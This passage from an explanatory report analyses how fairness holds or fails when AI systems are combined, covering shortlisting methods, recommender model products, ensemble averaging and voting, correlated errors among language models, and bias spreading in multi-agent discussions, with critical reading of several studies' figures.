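Systems that must choose a fixed number of people need a different method, because accepting one person takes a place from another. In PermuteThenClassify, the system puts all the applicants in a random order and applies a fair rule to each in turn until it has filled every place. If the number of applicants left equals the number of places left, it accepts all the remaining applicants. The order must be random because a fixed order can put the people at the end at a disadvantage. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of loan software that sorts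 applications by surname, so that Adams and Alvarez get a decision before the money runs out but Zhang and Zou may not.

WeightedSampling instead draws one shortlist at random from all possible shortlists, giving better odds to those with stronger members. This makes better use of the applicants' scores, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100.

Dwork and colleagues examine how the stage after a fair shortlist must work for the whole process to be fair. The simplest safeguard is for that stage to score each person without regard to who else is on the shortlist. Equally qualified people then have equal chances at both stages, and so equal chances overall, as long as the stages' random elements are independent. For people whose qualifications are similar but not equal, the difference in overall chances can exceed the limit for a single stage, but with two stages it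 is never more than twice that limit.

If the later stage does compare people, fairness is still possible under two conditions. Replacing one person on a shortlist with a similar person must not change the score for that place by much. The shortlisting method must also be consistent, meaning that if one person is more likely to be chosen than another, this holds whoever else is on the shortlist. PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling both meet the second condition, but the program that shortlisted Maria and Tom does not, because it chooses between only two particular pairs.

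### When fixing the components works

These theorems mostly describe what can go wrong in the worst case. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, asked how often it goes wrong in practice. They studied recommender systems that choose what to show a user by multiplying scores from several models and ranking items by the result.

They begin with a case in which fairness does not carry over. Four books have scores for how likely a user is to click and for the rating a reader would then give:

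| | Non-White author | Non-White author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On either score alone, non-White authors rank first and last and White authors take the middle two places, so neither group has a clear advantage. Multiplying the two scores puts both White authors in the top two places.

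The researchers then prove that fairness does carry over under certain conditions. The first condition concerns how prominently each group appears in the ranking, which the theorem measures only by whether an item is in the top or bottom half. If two models each give both groups the same median score, the combined score also has equal medians, provided that the scores in each group are distributed symmetrically before and after combination. The proof uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Averages always add up in this way but medians generally do not, so the proof relies on symmetry, which makes the two equal.

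The second condition concerns accuracy, meaning how often the system ranks an item the user clicked above one from the other group that the user ignored. If the models all rank every pair of items in the same order, the combined ranking keeps that order, so if each model is equally accurate for both groups, the whole system is too. Fairness can also carry over if the differences in the models' rankings cancel out.

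A simulation shows that the effect of correcting each model depends on how the models' scores are related. Two models both favored one group, which received 76% of the exposure in the ranking. The correction gave both groups the same distribution of scores in each model. When the models' scores were independent within each group, this reduced the exposure gap from 0.53 to 0.04. In a second version, items in the less favored group that scored high on one model scored low on the other, and the same correction only reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.25. That group's combined scores bunched in the middle, so few of its items reached the top. Similarly, the two hiring filters failed because they agreed about men but not about women.

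The main evidence comes from a large recommender system in commercial use, with one model that predicts clicks and two that predict user satisfaction. The system ranked clicked items correctly 58.6% of the time for one group and 74.1% for the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The researchers first simulated corrections by adjusting the recorded scores:

| Models corrected | Remaining gap (points) |
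|---|---|
| None | 15.5 |
| Clicks only | 9.4 |
| First satisfaction model only | 7.4 |
| Second satisfaction model only | 12.1 |
| All three | 2.2 |

Correcting all three models removed about 86% of the gap, and the small gap that remained favored the other group. The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty for unequal accuracy. Retraining any single model left a gap of 6.7 to 8.8 points, while retraining all three separately left a gap of 1.3 points. They attribute this success partly to correlations among most of the models' scores. All three models also favored the same group, so their biases did not cancel and every correction helped.

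### Do agent pipelines meet the conditions?

This result is encouraging for systems that calculate several scores for everyone and multiply or add them. But a pipeline of agents usually differs from these systems in ways that affect whether the result's conditions hold.

In the recommender, every model scores every item, so correcting one model does not change the other models' scores. In a hiring pipeline, a change in one step can alter the input to the next. The retriever selects which candidates the scoring model scores, and the agent may then read that model's summary as well as its score. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports changes in outcomes that the agents' individual behavior did not explain.

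The symmetry condition is also unlikely to hold. A cutoff removes the lower part of the score distribution, so the remaining scores are lopsided. Language models' scores also often cluster at certain values. GPT-3.5, for example, scored résumés mostly in multiples of five. And equal representation in the top half of a ranking is weak evidence about a system that interviews only the top 2%, where a difference in the spread of two groups' scores can matter more than a difference in their middle scores.

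The condition on agreement is easier to check. A tester can run two filters on the same full set of applicants, without letting either one remove anybody, and count how often they give the same answer. If each filter passes a share $s$ of a group and they agree on a share $a$, the share that passes both is

$$\frac{a + 2s - 1}{2}$$

For the two filters in the hiring example, $s$ was 0.5 for both sexes, but $a$ was 1 for men and 0.5 for women, so the final rates were 50% for men and 25% for women. If both $s$ and $a$ are the same for each group, the final rates will be equal. With three or more filters, the tester has to count how many people pass them all, because comparing the filters in pairs is not enough.

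Developers can also design a pipeline to come closer to meeting the conditions. An agent meets the requirement to ignore the rest of the shortlist if it scores applicants one at a time rather than ranking finalists side by side. Hiding earlier scores from the agent prevents a penalty in one step from influencing the next. Before retraining anything, a developer can simulate a correction by adjusting the recorded scores, as Wang, Thain and colleagues did. If later steps read those scores, the developer also has to rerun those steps with the corrected scores and compare the final decisions.

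## Combining independent models by averaging or voting

In a pipeline, one component decides which applicants the next one sees. An ensemble can instead have every member judge every applicant independently, then combine their answers by a fixed rule. Developers do this mainly to improve accuracy, because when one member is wrong, another is often right. Biases can cancel in the same way, but only if the members don't share them.

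### Averaging the scores

If $g_i$ is the difference between two groups' average scores from member $i$, the average of $K$ members' scores has the gap

$$\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}$$

Suppose one model scores women 6 points below equally qualified men, and another scores them 6 points above. The average of the two scores has no gap. If a developer removes the bias from only the first model, the average favors women by 3 points. If both models scored women 6 points lower, the average would too, and adding more models with the same bias would not reduce the gap.

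Selection rates average in the same way if an employer picks a model at random for each applicant. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.80. Picking between them at random would favor women by 1.94 points. Debiasing only GPT-3.5 would increase the gap in favor of women to 2.90 points, while debiasing only Haiku would favor men by 0.96 points.

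Bone and colleagues tested ten models. In the base versions, a Black name changed the callback rate by between −7 and +4 points. These effects averaged 2.5 points in size, but they went in different directions and nearly cancelled, with a mean of −0.3 points. The age effects did not cancel, because all ten post-trained versions called back older applicants less often, by 1 to 13 points and by about 5.5 points on average.

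Averaging models that share a bias can widen the gap in pass rates between groups, because it reduces the random noise that had kept those rates closer together. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and a model gives equally qualified applicants an average of 71 points if they are men and 69 if they are women, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 4 points. About 60% of the men and 40% of the women pass. Averaging four such models with independent noise halves the standard deviation. The average scores still differ by 2 points, but now 69% of the men and 31% of the women pass.

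### Taking a majority vote

If three members each say yes to an applicant with probability $p$, independently of each other, all three say yes with probability $p^3$ and exactly two do with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The probability of a majority is the sum:

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Each member's rates for the two groups | Rates after the vote | Gap before and after (points) | Impact ratio before and after |
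|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 97.2% and 89.6% | 10 → 7.6 | 0.89 → 0.92 |
| 60% and 50% | 64.8% and 50.0% | 10 → 14.8 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
| 20% and 16% | 10.4% and 6.9% | 4 → 3.5 | 0.80 → 0.66 |

Majority voting pushes selection rates away from 50%, toward 0 or 100%. A small gap therefore widens if both rates lie between about 21% and 79%, and narrows if both are above or both below that range. In the last row, which is closest to most hiring, the gap shrinks a little, but three members that each just meet the four-fifths rule clearly fail it when they vote together. If a single yes were enough to select a candidate, the rates would be 48.8% and 40.7%, and the ratio would be 0.83.

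A single biased model also affects a vote differently from an average. In a vote of three models, its answer matters only when the other two disagree. If the other two are unbiased and each independently says yes to half the applicants, they disagree on half of them, so a 10-point gap between groups in the biased model's yes rate shrinks to 5 points after the vote. If they each say yes to 90% of applicants, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. Picking one of the three models at random would leave a gap of 3.3 points in either case.

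The formula applies to one applicant's chances, not to a group's average. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of accepting any man, a 90% chance of accepting half the women, and a 30% chance of accepting the other half. Both groups average 60%, but the vote accepts 64.8% of the men and 59.4% of the women. *PACE* (2026), which studies teams of language models, makes the same point about accuracy: voting helps on questions that a model gets right more than half the time and hurts on the rest, so the model's average accuracy does not determine how accurate a vote will be.

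### Equal members, unequal votes

Members can also be equally accurate for two groups but make more similar mistakes about one of them. Suppose each of three members accepts 70% of the qualified people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. The members' errors are independent for group A, but all three reject the same people in group B, perhaps because they learned from the same few examples of that group.

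| Number of yes votes | Qualified people in group A | Qualified people in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 70% |

A majority vote accepts 78.4% of group A and 70% of group B. No test of a single member could have revealed this 8.4-point gap, and there is no biased member to repair. Which group the gap favors depends on the voting rule and on the members' acceptance rate. If acceptance required all three votes, the system would accept 34.3% of group A and 70% of group B. If each member accepted only 30% of each group, a majority vote would accept 21.6% of group A and 30% of group B.

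Between these extremes, statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The votes of $K$ members then carry about as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With three members and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5 votes.

If every member of an ensemble gives the same answer to both versions of each case in a paired test, the ensemble will too under any voting rule. But members with no group gap can still form an ensemble that has one, because a member's answers can change in both directions and the changes cancel out in its average. A low flip rate among the members is therefore more reassuring than a small gap.

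### Unequal benefits in image classifiers

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that real ensembles can help one group more than another. They trained sets of ten neural networks on the same images, changing only the random seed, and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. Some networks predicted a person's age, gender or race from face photos in the FairFace and UTKFace collections. Others judged whether a chest X-ray from the CheXpert collection was free of abnormal findings. The researchers compared groups by age (under 40, or 40 and older), gender and race, in 15 combinations of dataset, prediction and group.

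Accuracy rose in every combination, but the gaps between groups did not all move the same way. These are selected gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points:

| Dataset and prediction | Groups compared | Single network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Gender | 15.3 | 17.1 |
| FairFace, age | Race | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| FairFace, gender | Age | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| UTKFace, age | Gender | 24.0 | 25.5 |
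| CheXpert, no finding | Age | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Race | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The largest changes widened the gaps, but only by about 2 points, much less than the gaps the single networks already had. For age and chest X-rays, the original 17-point gap is the greater concern.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the changes to differences between groups in diversity, meaning how much the networks' predictions for the same image differ. They calculate diversity for each image from the probabilities that the networks assigned to the correct answer, as the logarithm of the average probability minus the average of the logarithms. Two networks that both assign 0.7 have a diversity of zero, while two that assign 0.9 and 0.5 have a diversity of 0.04. The groups differed substantially in diversity where ensembling changed the gaps, and little where it didn't. The example with groups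 A and B shows the same mechanism.

To check that diversity was the cause, the researchers built an artificial task of telling T-shirts from shirts. For one group, each input combined a picture with random noise. For the other group, they replaced more and more of the noise with a second picture of the same kind of garment, which gave the networks different features to rely on. With no second picture, ensembling hardly changed the gap in true positive rates between the groups. As the second picture became clearer, ensembling widened the gap by 1.4, then 3.7, then 5.5 points.

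Using a separate cutoff for each group made the ensemble fairer, but giving the fairer networks more weight did not reliably help. When the networks predicted gender, the ensemble's rates of positive predictions for younger and older people differed by 14.2 points. Separate cutoffs reduced this gap to 5.5 points and lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 91.1%. Moving the cutoff has a more predictable effect on an ensemble than on a single network, because an average of ten probabilities reflects uncertainty better than one network's probability does. Cutoffs chosen with FairFace photos were only partly effective on a new dataset, UTKFace, where they reduced the corresponding gap from 18.1 to 11.7 points, although the target was 5. In hiring, separate cutoffs would also face the legal objection described earlier.

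### Why another study found the opposite

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, had reached a more favorable conclusion from similar ensembles of up to 50 networks. They mostly compared the ten kinds of object that a single network recognized best with the ten it recognized worst. With one type of network, an ensemble of 20 raised accuracy on the worst ten from 44.4% to 57.3%, but on the best ten only from 91.5% to 92.9%. Accuracy on the worst ten kept rising as networks were added, even after overall accuracy had levelled off. In a test on celebrity photos, where blond men were rare, accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4% to 21.8%.

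Both teams point to disagreement between the models in an ensemble to explain their results, but the disagreement benefited different groups. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, pairs of networks disagreed on 39.9% of images of the worst-recognized objects and 7.8% of images of the best-recognized ones, so the weakest categories had the most to gain from ensembling. Groups defined by age, gender or race need not follow this pattern. When the FairFace networks predicted age, ensembling raised the true positive rate for men and left it unchanged for women.

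The teams also asked different questions. Ko and colleagues asked whether the worst-off group improved. Schweighofer and colleagues' ensembles also met that standard, since accuracy rose for both groups in all 15 combinations. But both groups can improve while the gap between them widens. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% for one group and from 70% to 72% for another, the gap grows from 10 to 12 points. The improvement probably matters more for medical scans, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another's, and the gap matters more when people compete for a fixed number of jobs.

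The result for blond men also illustrates a difference between averaging and voting. If each of three networks independently had a 9.4% chance of classifying any photo correctly, a majority vote would reduce accuracy to 2.5%. Accuracy can rise instead if some photos are much easier than others, or if the networks' probabilities are averaged, because averaging takes account of confidence. If three networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, it loses a vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.6, so averaging selects it.

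### Votes among language models

Research on voting among language models has mostly measured accuracy rather than gaps between demographic groups, but it shows how far the voters are from being independent. The simplest ensemble is one model asked the same question several times. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the vote then converges on the model's most common answer. This removes noise, but it can turn a slight preference for one name over another into a firm one, just as always picking the likelier answer does.

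Separate copies of a model also make nearly the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models as graders of other models' answers and found that errors within panels of Qwen3 models had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972. Taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of one small Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different developers did not by itself make the errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes recovered a third independent vote.

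Models also tend to make similar errors when they rate résumés. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate résumés for specific jobs and compared their ratings with human ones. For typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher for more accurate models. An employer who combines the best models available may therefore get less diverse errors than one who combines weaker models.

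Panels reduce bias more when their members' biases are unrelated. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the best method of forming three-model panels reduced the average size of the bias by 37.0% for sentiment ratings and 34.6% for toxicity ratings. Averaging three unrelated biases would reduce it by about 42% if the biases followed a normal distribution centered on zero. These ratings are of texts, though, and models with different biases about toxicity could still share a bias about applicants.

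Some demographic biases seem to be widely shared among models. *Disparity Laundering* had five copies of a model assess each emergency patient independently and took the median, which on an ordered scale works like a majority vote. With each of five different models, changing the patient's stated race altered the median triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, and most of these changes gave the Black version more urgent care. For Llama, 99 changes favored the Black version and 11 favored the White one. Combining the five models could hardly cancel a bias they all have. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* also found consistent racial effects across ten configurations of five model families. By contrast, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that race and sex had small effects on advice about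 dental X-rays, and that these effects differed between three commercial models, so averaging might dilute them.

The data from Bone and colleagues also show that even a lenient panel would reject older applicants more often than younger ones. If an applicant needed the support of only two of the ten post-trained models, the panel would reject the applicant when at least nine models usually preferred the rival candidate. That happened in 20.1% of cases with an older applicant and 14.5% of cases with a younger one.

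Voting over versions of a question, rather than over different models, can remove the effect of a cue. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes a system that rewrites each question for patients of several races and genders, puts every version to the same model, and returns the most common answer. If the set of versions is always the same, the patient's own race and gender cannot affect the result, apart from random variation. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) proposes a similar vote over paraphrases, to reduce differences caused by how members of different groups write. In hiring, the first method would work for names but not for proxies that the software fails to rewrite. It would also be wrong for medical questions where sex or age should change the answer.

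### Predicting the result of a vote

An auditor needs the members' answers to the same cases, broken down by group, to predict the gap between groups in an ensemble's results. If the ensemble averages scores, the auditor can calculate the gap in the average from the size and direction of each member's gap. To predict how many people pass a cutoff, the auditor also needs the spread of the averaged scores in each group.

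To audit a vote, the auditor has to count how many people in each group received no yes votes, one, two and so on, as in the table for groups A and B, because each member's acceptance rate is not enough to determine the result. These counts reflect both the members' shared errors and the differences between easy and hard cases. They also give the acceptance rate under any rule that treats the members equally, whether it requires one yes vote, all of them or any number in between. If the auditor knows who is qualified, separate counts for qualified and unqualified people show whether the vote changes the true positive and false positive rates equally for both groups.

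Pairwise correlations are a useful summary, but an overall figure can hide that the correlation is high for one group and low for another. The auditor can also simulate debiasing one model, as in a pipeline, but doesn't need to rerun the others because they don't take its answers as input.

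## Agents that discuss before deciding

In a vote, each agent answers alone and a fixed rule counts the answers, whereas agents in a discussion read one another's answers and can change their own before the count. Discussion can therefore spread one agent's bias to the others, but it can also correct that bias.

### From first answers to a decision

Most discussions between agents follow the same steps:

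1. Each agent reads the case and gives a first answer, usually with a reason.
2. The system shows each agent the answers of some or all of the others.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. This exchange may repeat for several rounds.
4. A consensus rule turns the last answers into one decision. It may end the discussion once everyone agrees, or take a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds.

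In some designs, all the agents write a first answer before seeing anyone else's. In others, they speak in turn, so the second agent has read the first one's opinion, and a bias in the first speaker can reach everybody. Both designs require a separate reply from each agent. The panel in AgentFairBench only imitates such a discussion, because one model writes both sides of the debate in a single reply.

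Discussion among agents can correct a bias or spread it. Suppose three agents consider a woman for an engineering job, and one rejects her because it assumes she has never worked on a building site. That agent may change its answer if another points to the site work on her résumé, or the other two may accept its assumption and reject her too.

Discussion can also create a gap between groups even when no agent shows one on its own. Suppose each of three agents independently says yes to 60% of men and 60% of women. A majority vote would accept 64.8% of both, including 43.2% by two votes to one. Now suppose the agents discuss each candidate first, and the majority prevails except when two agents favor a woman and the third objects. In half of those cases, the objector persuades the other two. The system still accepts 64.8% of the men but only 43.2% of the women. A paired test of each agent alone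 would miss this gap because it never exposes the agent to another agent's objection.

### Twenty systems and two financial datasets

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in financial predictions. They combined ten models from five developers into 20 systems, most with three agents. Twelve systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The agents discussed each case until they all agreed, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, which was rare, the last agent's answer counted.

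The researchers compared results only by gender. Their main measure was the accuracy gap, the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women, regardless of which was higher. They highlight three of the income systems:

| Members, with each one's accuracy gap when working alone (points) | Gap after speaking in turn | Gap after independent first drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8), Mistral Nemo (11.5) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
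| Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.5), GPT-4.1 mini (10.8), GPT-4.1 (10.9) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Grok 4 (15.8), Claude Sonnet 4 (8.0) | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. In the third, discussion brought the gap close to that of its least biased member. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a system's bias from the bias of its members.

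They also compared every system with each of its members. Discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. The gap in true positive rates fell much more, by a median of 80% on both. But in the top 1% of income comparisons, the accuracy gap more than doubled, and in the most extreme case, the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that were correct) grew roughly tenfold.

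### How much of this could be chance

The income systems were tested on only 488 people. If half were women and a system was right about 80% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{244} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{244}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points, so a measured gap of 11 points could plausibly reflect a true gap anywhere from 4 to 18.

Comparing a system with one of its members is more precise, because both judged the same people. Only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If those were 5% of all cases, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 2 points. If they were 10%, it would be nearly 3. The first system's gap was at most 2.1 points larger than its most biased member's, and the second system's gap was at most 1.8 points smaller than its least biased member's. Chance could easily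 explain either difference. Madigan and colleagues report no uncertainty ranges or repeated runs.

The long tail of large increases comes partly from measuring change as a percentage. A one-point increase is a 10% rise for a gap of 10 points, but a 1,000% rise for a gap of 0.1 points. A gap also can't shrink by more than 100%, but it can grow without limit. Random variation alone would therefore produce a long tail of increases.

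The tenfold increase, for example, comes from comparing Grok 4 alone, which had a precision gap of 2.3 points, with its group, the third in the table, which had a gap of 25.6. But Claude Sonnet 4, in the same group, had a gap of 27.7 points on its own. Similarly, the largest increases in the income accuracy gap come from comparing one system, which had a gap of 12.1 points, with GPT-4o mini, which had a gap of 5.2. The system's other two members had gaps of 10.8 and 14.2 points on their own.

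The full income table gives 21 results, since most systems used both kinds of discussion. In 12 of them, the system's accuracy gap was within the range of its members' gaps. In six it was smaller than every member's gap, and in three it was larger, by at most 2.1 points. The credit results are harder to assess because the published summary doesn't match the full table. The summary puts the 99th percentile of increases in the accuracy gap at 131%, but in the table GPT-4o mini's gap rose from 0.6 points to 4.4 in its group, an increase of more than 600%. With only 48 comparisons, one increase that large should put the 99th percentile above 131%.

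Single models were instructed not to give reasons, while models in a discussion were required to give them. Some of the changes could therefore come from writing out reasons rather than from the discussion itself.

The evidence that discussion produces more bias than any member started with is weak. Madigan and colleagues' advice that companies test the whole system still holds, because members of the same group often had very different gaps, and the single-model results didn't show which member the group would end up resembling.

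### Adding a bias on purpose

It is easier to trace how a bias spreads between agents if researchers introduce it themselves. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* instructed chosen agents to favor one gender in borderline cases, then measured how much the system's predictions changed. The agents predicted which students would fail a course, using the records of 395 students of mathematics and 649 students of Portuguese. They passed their work down a pipeline and did not debate, so the study shows how a bias spreads between agents but not how agents respond to disagreement.

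Its measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), compares predicted failure rates with and without the instruction:

$$\text{FBS} = (b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

Here $b$ is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction and $r$ is the rate with it. The subscript $f$ marks the favored group and $o$ the other group. Suppose an instruction to favor women lowers their predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 34%. The FBS is 0.10 + 0.04, or 0.14. The FBS is the change in the gap between the groups, so it leaves out any gap that existed before the instruction.

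The fullest version of the pipeline had three agents and a statistical model. One agent summarized patterns in the data, and a second predicted each student's risk of failing. The statistical model, trained on other students' results, made its own prediction. If the two predictions agreed on whether the student would pass, the system used the statistical one. Otherwise, a third agent acted as judge.

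The researchers report that biased agents together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their results for the mathematics students, with an instruction to favor women, allow a check:

| Model used for all three agents | Sum of FBS when one agent at a time had the instruction | FBS when all three had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
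| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only Gemini 3's results clearly support the claim. For GPT-5.4, the joint effect exceeded the sum by 0.033, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.05. For the other three models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. On the Portuguese data, the joint effect exceeded the sum for three of the five models, but chance could explain all three differences. The mathematics results also come from only about 79 students, because the researchers used the others to train the statistical model and prepare the summary.

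A plausible explanation for the Gemini result is that a biased predictor creates more disputes and a biased judge decides more of them in the predictor's favor, so each increases the other's effect. Suppose that an unbiased predictor would pass 5 women whom the statistical model would fail, and a biased one would pass 30. An unbiased judge sides with the predictor in 20% of these disputes, and a biased judge in 90%. On average, 1 of these women passes if neither agent is biased, 6 if only the predictor is, 4.5 if only the judge is, and 27 if both are.

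The statistical model worked well as a check when only the predicting agent had the instruction. Across the five models, the average FBS was 0.205 in a simpler pipeline without the statistical model and judge, and 0.054 with them, a 74% reduction. When every agent had the instruction, the reduction was only about 30%. A statistical model can also be biased itself if it learns from biased records. That bias would not show up in the FBS, because it is present both with and without the instruction.

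### Stereotypes in a group

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied biases that models already have. It used questions from three stereotype benchmarks, such as which of two people got drunk at an office party, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Four agents discussed each question for up to four rounds. Some agents represented the two social groups named in the question, some represented unrelated groups, and some had no group.

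The researchers also varied the instructions. Cooperating agents looked for the best joint answer, debating agents critiqued one another's arguments, and competing agents argued for their own group's answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini avoided a stereotyped answer on BBQ, one of the benchmarks. A discussion counts as a success only if all four agents avoid a stereotyped answer.

| | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent other groups | Agents have no group |
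|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Cooperation | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Debate | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Competition | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

Requiring all four agents to succeed puts discussions at a disadvantage. If four agents each independently avoided a stereotype 86.4% of the time, all four would do so only 55.7% of the time. The four cooperating agents all did so 84.3% of the time, perhaps partly because the same questions are difficult for every agent. These results don't show that cooperation made the model more biased.

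Competition hurt performance far more than this requirement can explain, at least when the agents represented the groups in the question. But the researchers had told those agents to argue for their group's answer, and a company has little reason to give a hiring panel that instruction. The cooperating agents with no assigned identity are the closest match to an ordinary panel, and they did exactly as well as a single agent. Smaller models did worse when they cooperated this way than when a single agent answered. On the same benchmark, the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.0% to 59.6%.

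Nguyen and colleagues also report that discussion amplified stereotypes more than threefold. This figure compares the number of stereotyped answers in a later round with the number at the start, so it too can be large when the starting number is small. The figure comes from competing agents that used one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first exchange. The researchers attribute this to beliefs the agents already shared. For example, agents representing Asian and Western groups both associated Africans with poverty, so they agreed almost immediately. When their stereotypes differed, each agent tended to defend its own. So if agents already share a bias, they give each other reasons for it and none of them offers an opposing view.

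### How conformity can lock in a bias

A small preference can grow if each agent tends to follow the majority. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this with a physics model of how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbors.

In one of Okawa's experiments, agents had to assign a task, such as arranging security or ordering food, to either Jane or John. Counting each choice of John as +1 and each choice of Jane as −1, let $m_t$ be the average choice in round $t$. A value of 0 is an even split, and 1 means that everyone chose John. Leaving out a term for random variation in small groups, the next round's average is

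$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The parameter $\lambda$ measures conformity, $z$ is the number of other agents each agent can see, $h$ is an agent's own bias, and $T$ is the amount of randomness, which Okawa controls with the model's temperature.

A chance majority grows if $\lambda z/T$ is above 1 and disappears if it is below 1, though in a group of three to ten agents the change between the two is gradual. Suppose the agents have no bias of their own, but 55% happen to choose John in the first round, so $m$ is 0.1. If $\lambda z/T$ is 2, $m$ rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 over the next four rounds and settles at about 0.96, with 98% choosing John. If $\lambda z/T$ is 0.5, $m$ falls to 0.05, then 0.025, and continues toward zero.

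Below the threshold, conformity still magnifies a real bias. When $\lambda z/T$ is 0.5, a small individual bias produces a group bias about twice as large.

The experiments mostly matched these predictions. At low temperatures, Llama 3.1 405B agents quickly became nearly unanimous on the gender task. But low temperature can have the same effect without any discussion, because an agent that always gives its most likely answer will choose John every time, even if it favors him only slightly. In the equation, even with $\lambda$ at zero, $m$ approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero.

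The GPT models in the study had negative estimated conformity on the gender task, meaning they tended to move away from the majority. GPT-4.1 Nano still produced near-unanimous choices at low temperatures, so individual bias and low randomness are a more likely explanation than conformity. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models had positive conformity, with DeepSeek's the highest.

Okawa tested several ways to prevent a biased consensus. Raising the temperature weakened it, as did letting each agent see fewer of the others. Mixing models also helped. When Okawa added a bias of varying strength to groups of three agents, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 with three copies of one model, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 with a mixture of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek.

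Giving the agents slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved results on two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and grading other models' answers. However, the biases in those tasks were a preference for US stocks and a model's preference for its own writing, so these results are weak evidence about gender bias. In hiring, higher temperatures also make each applicant's result depend more on luck.

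### Fewer connections or more

Okawa found less bias when agents saw fewer of the others' answers, and so did Nguyen and colleagues. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, groups of five cooperating GPT-4o mini agents avoided stereotypes in 81.8% of discussions when every agent saw all the others' answers, and in 86.9% when the agents formed a chain and saw only their neighbors' answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%.

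Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found the opposite pattern. Their agents predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission, with 1,000 cases per task, and the researchers compared results by gender. They replaced selected agents' answers with prewritten biased ones, then compared the discussion with an unaltered one. Decisions changed most when the agents formed a chain or a ring, and less when everyone, or nearly everyone, could see everyone else. When the others communicated through one central agent, replacing that agent's answer had more effect than replacing anyone else's.

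The results are compatible because the bias has a different source in each case. Suppose one of five agents gives a biased answer. In a chain, the next agent may see only that answer, while in a fully connected group it also sees three unbiased ones. But if four of the five already share a stereotype, full connection exposes the fifth to all four. More connections therefore probably reduce bias when it comes from one agent and increase it when most agents share it. No study has tested both situations with the same models and questions.

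Chataigner and colleagues also separate changes toward the inserted bias from changes away from it. The two can offset each other, as they do in a group gap. Some models adopted the bias, while others changed their answers without following it, or even moved against it. The final vote often cancelled these changes, so the result could look fair even when many decisions had changed.

### What makes a discussion fairer

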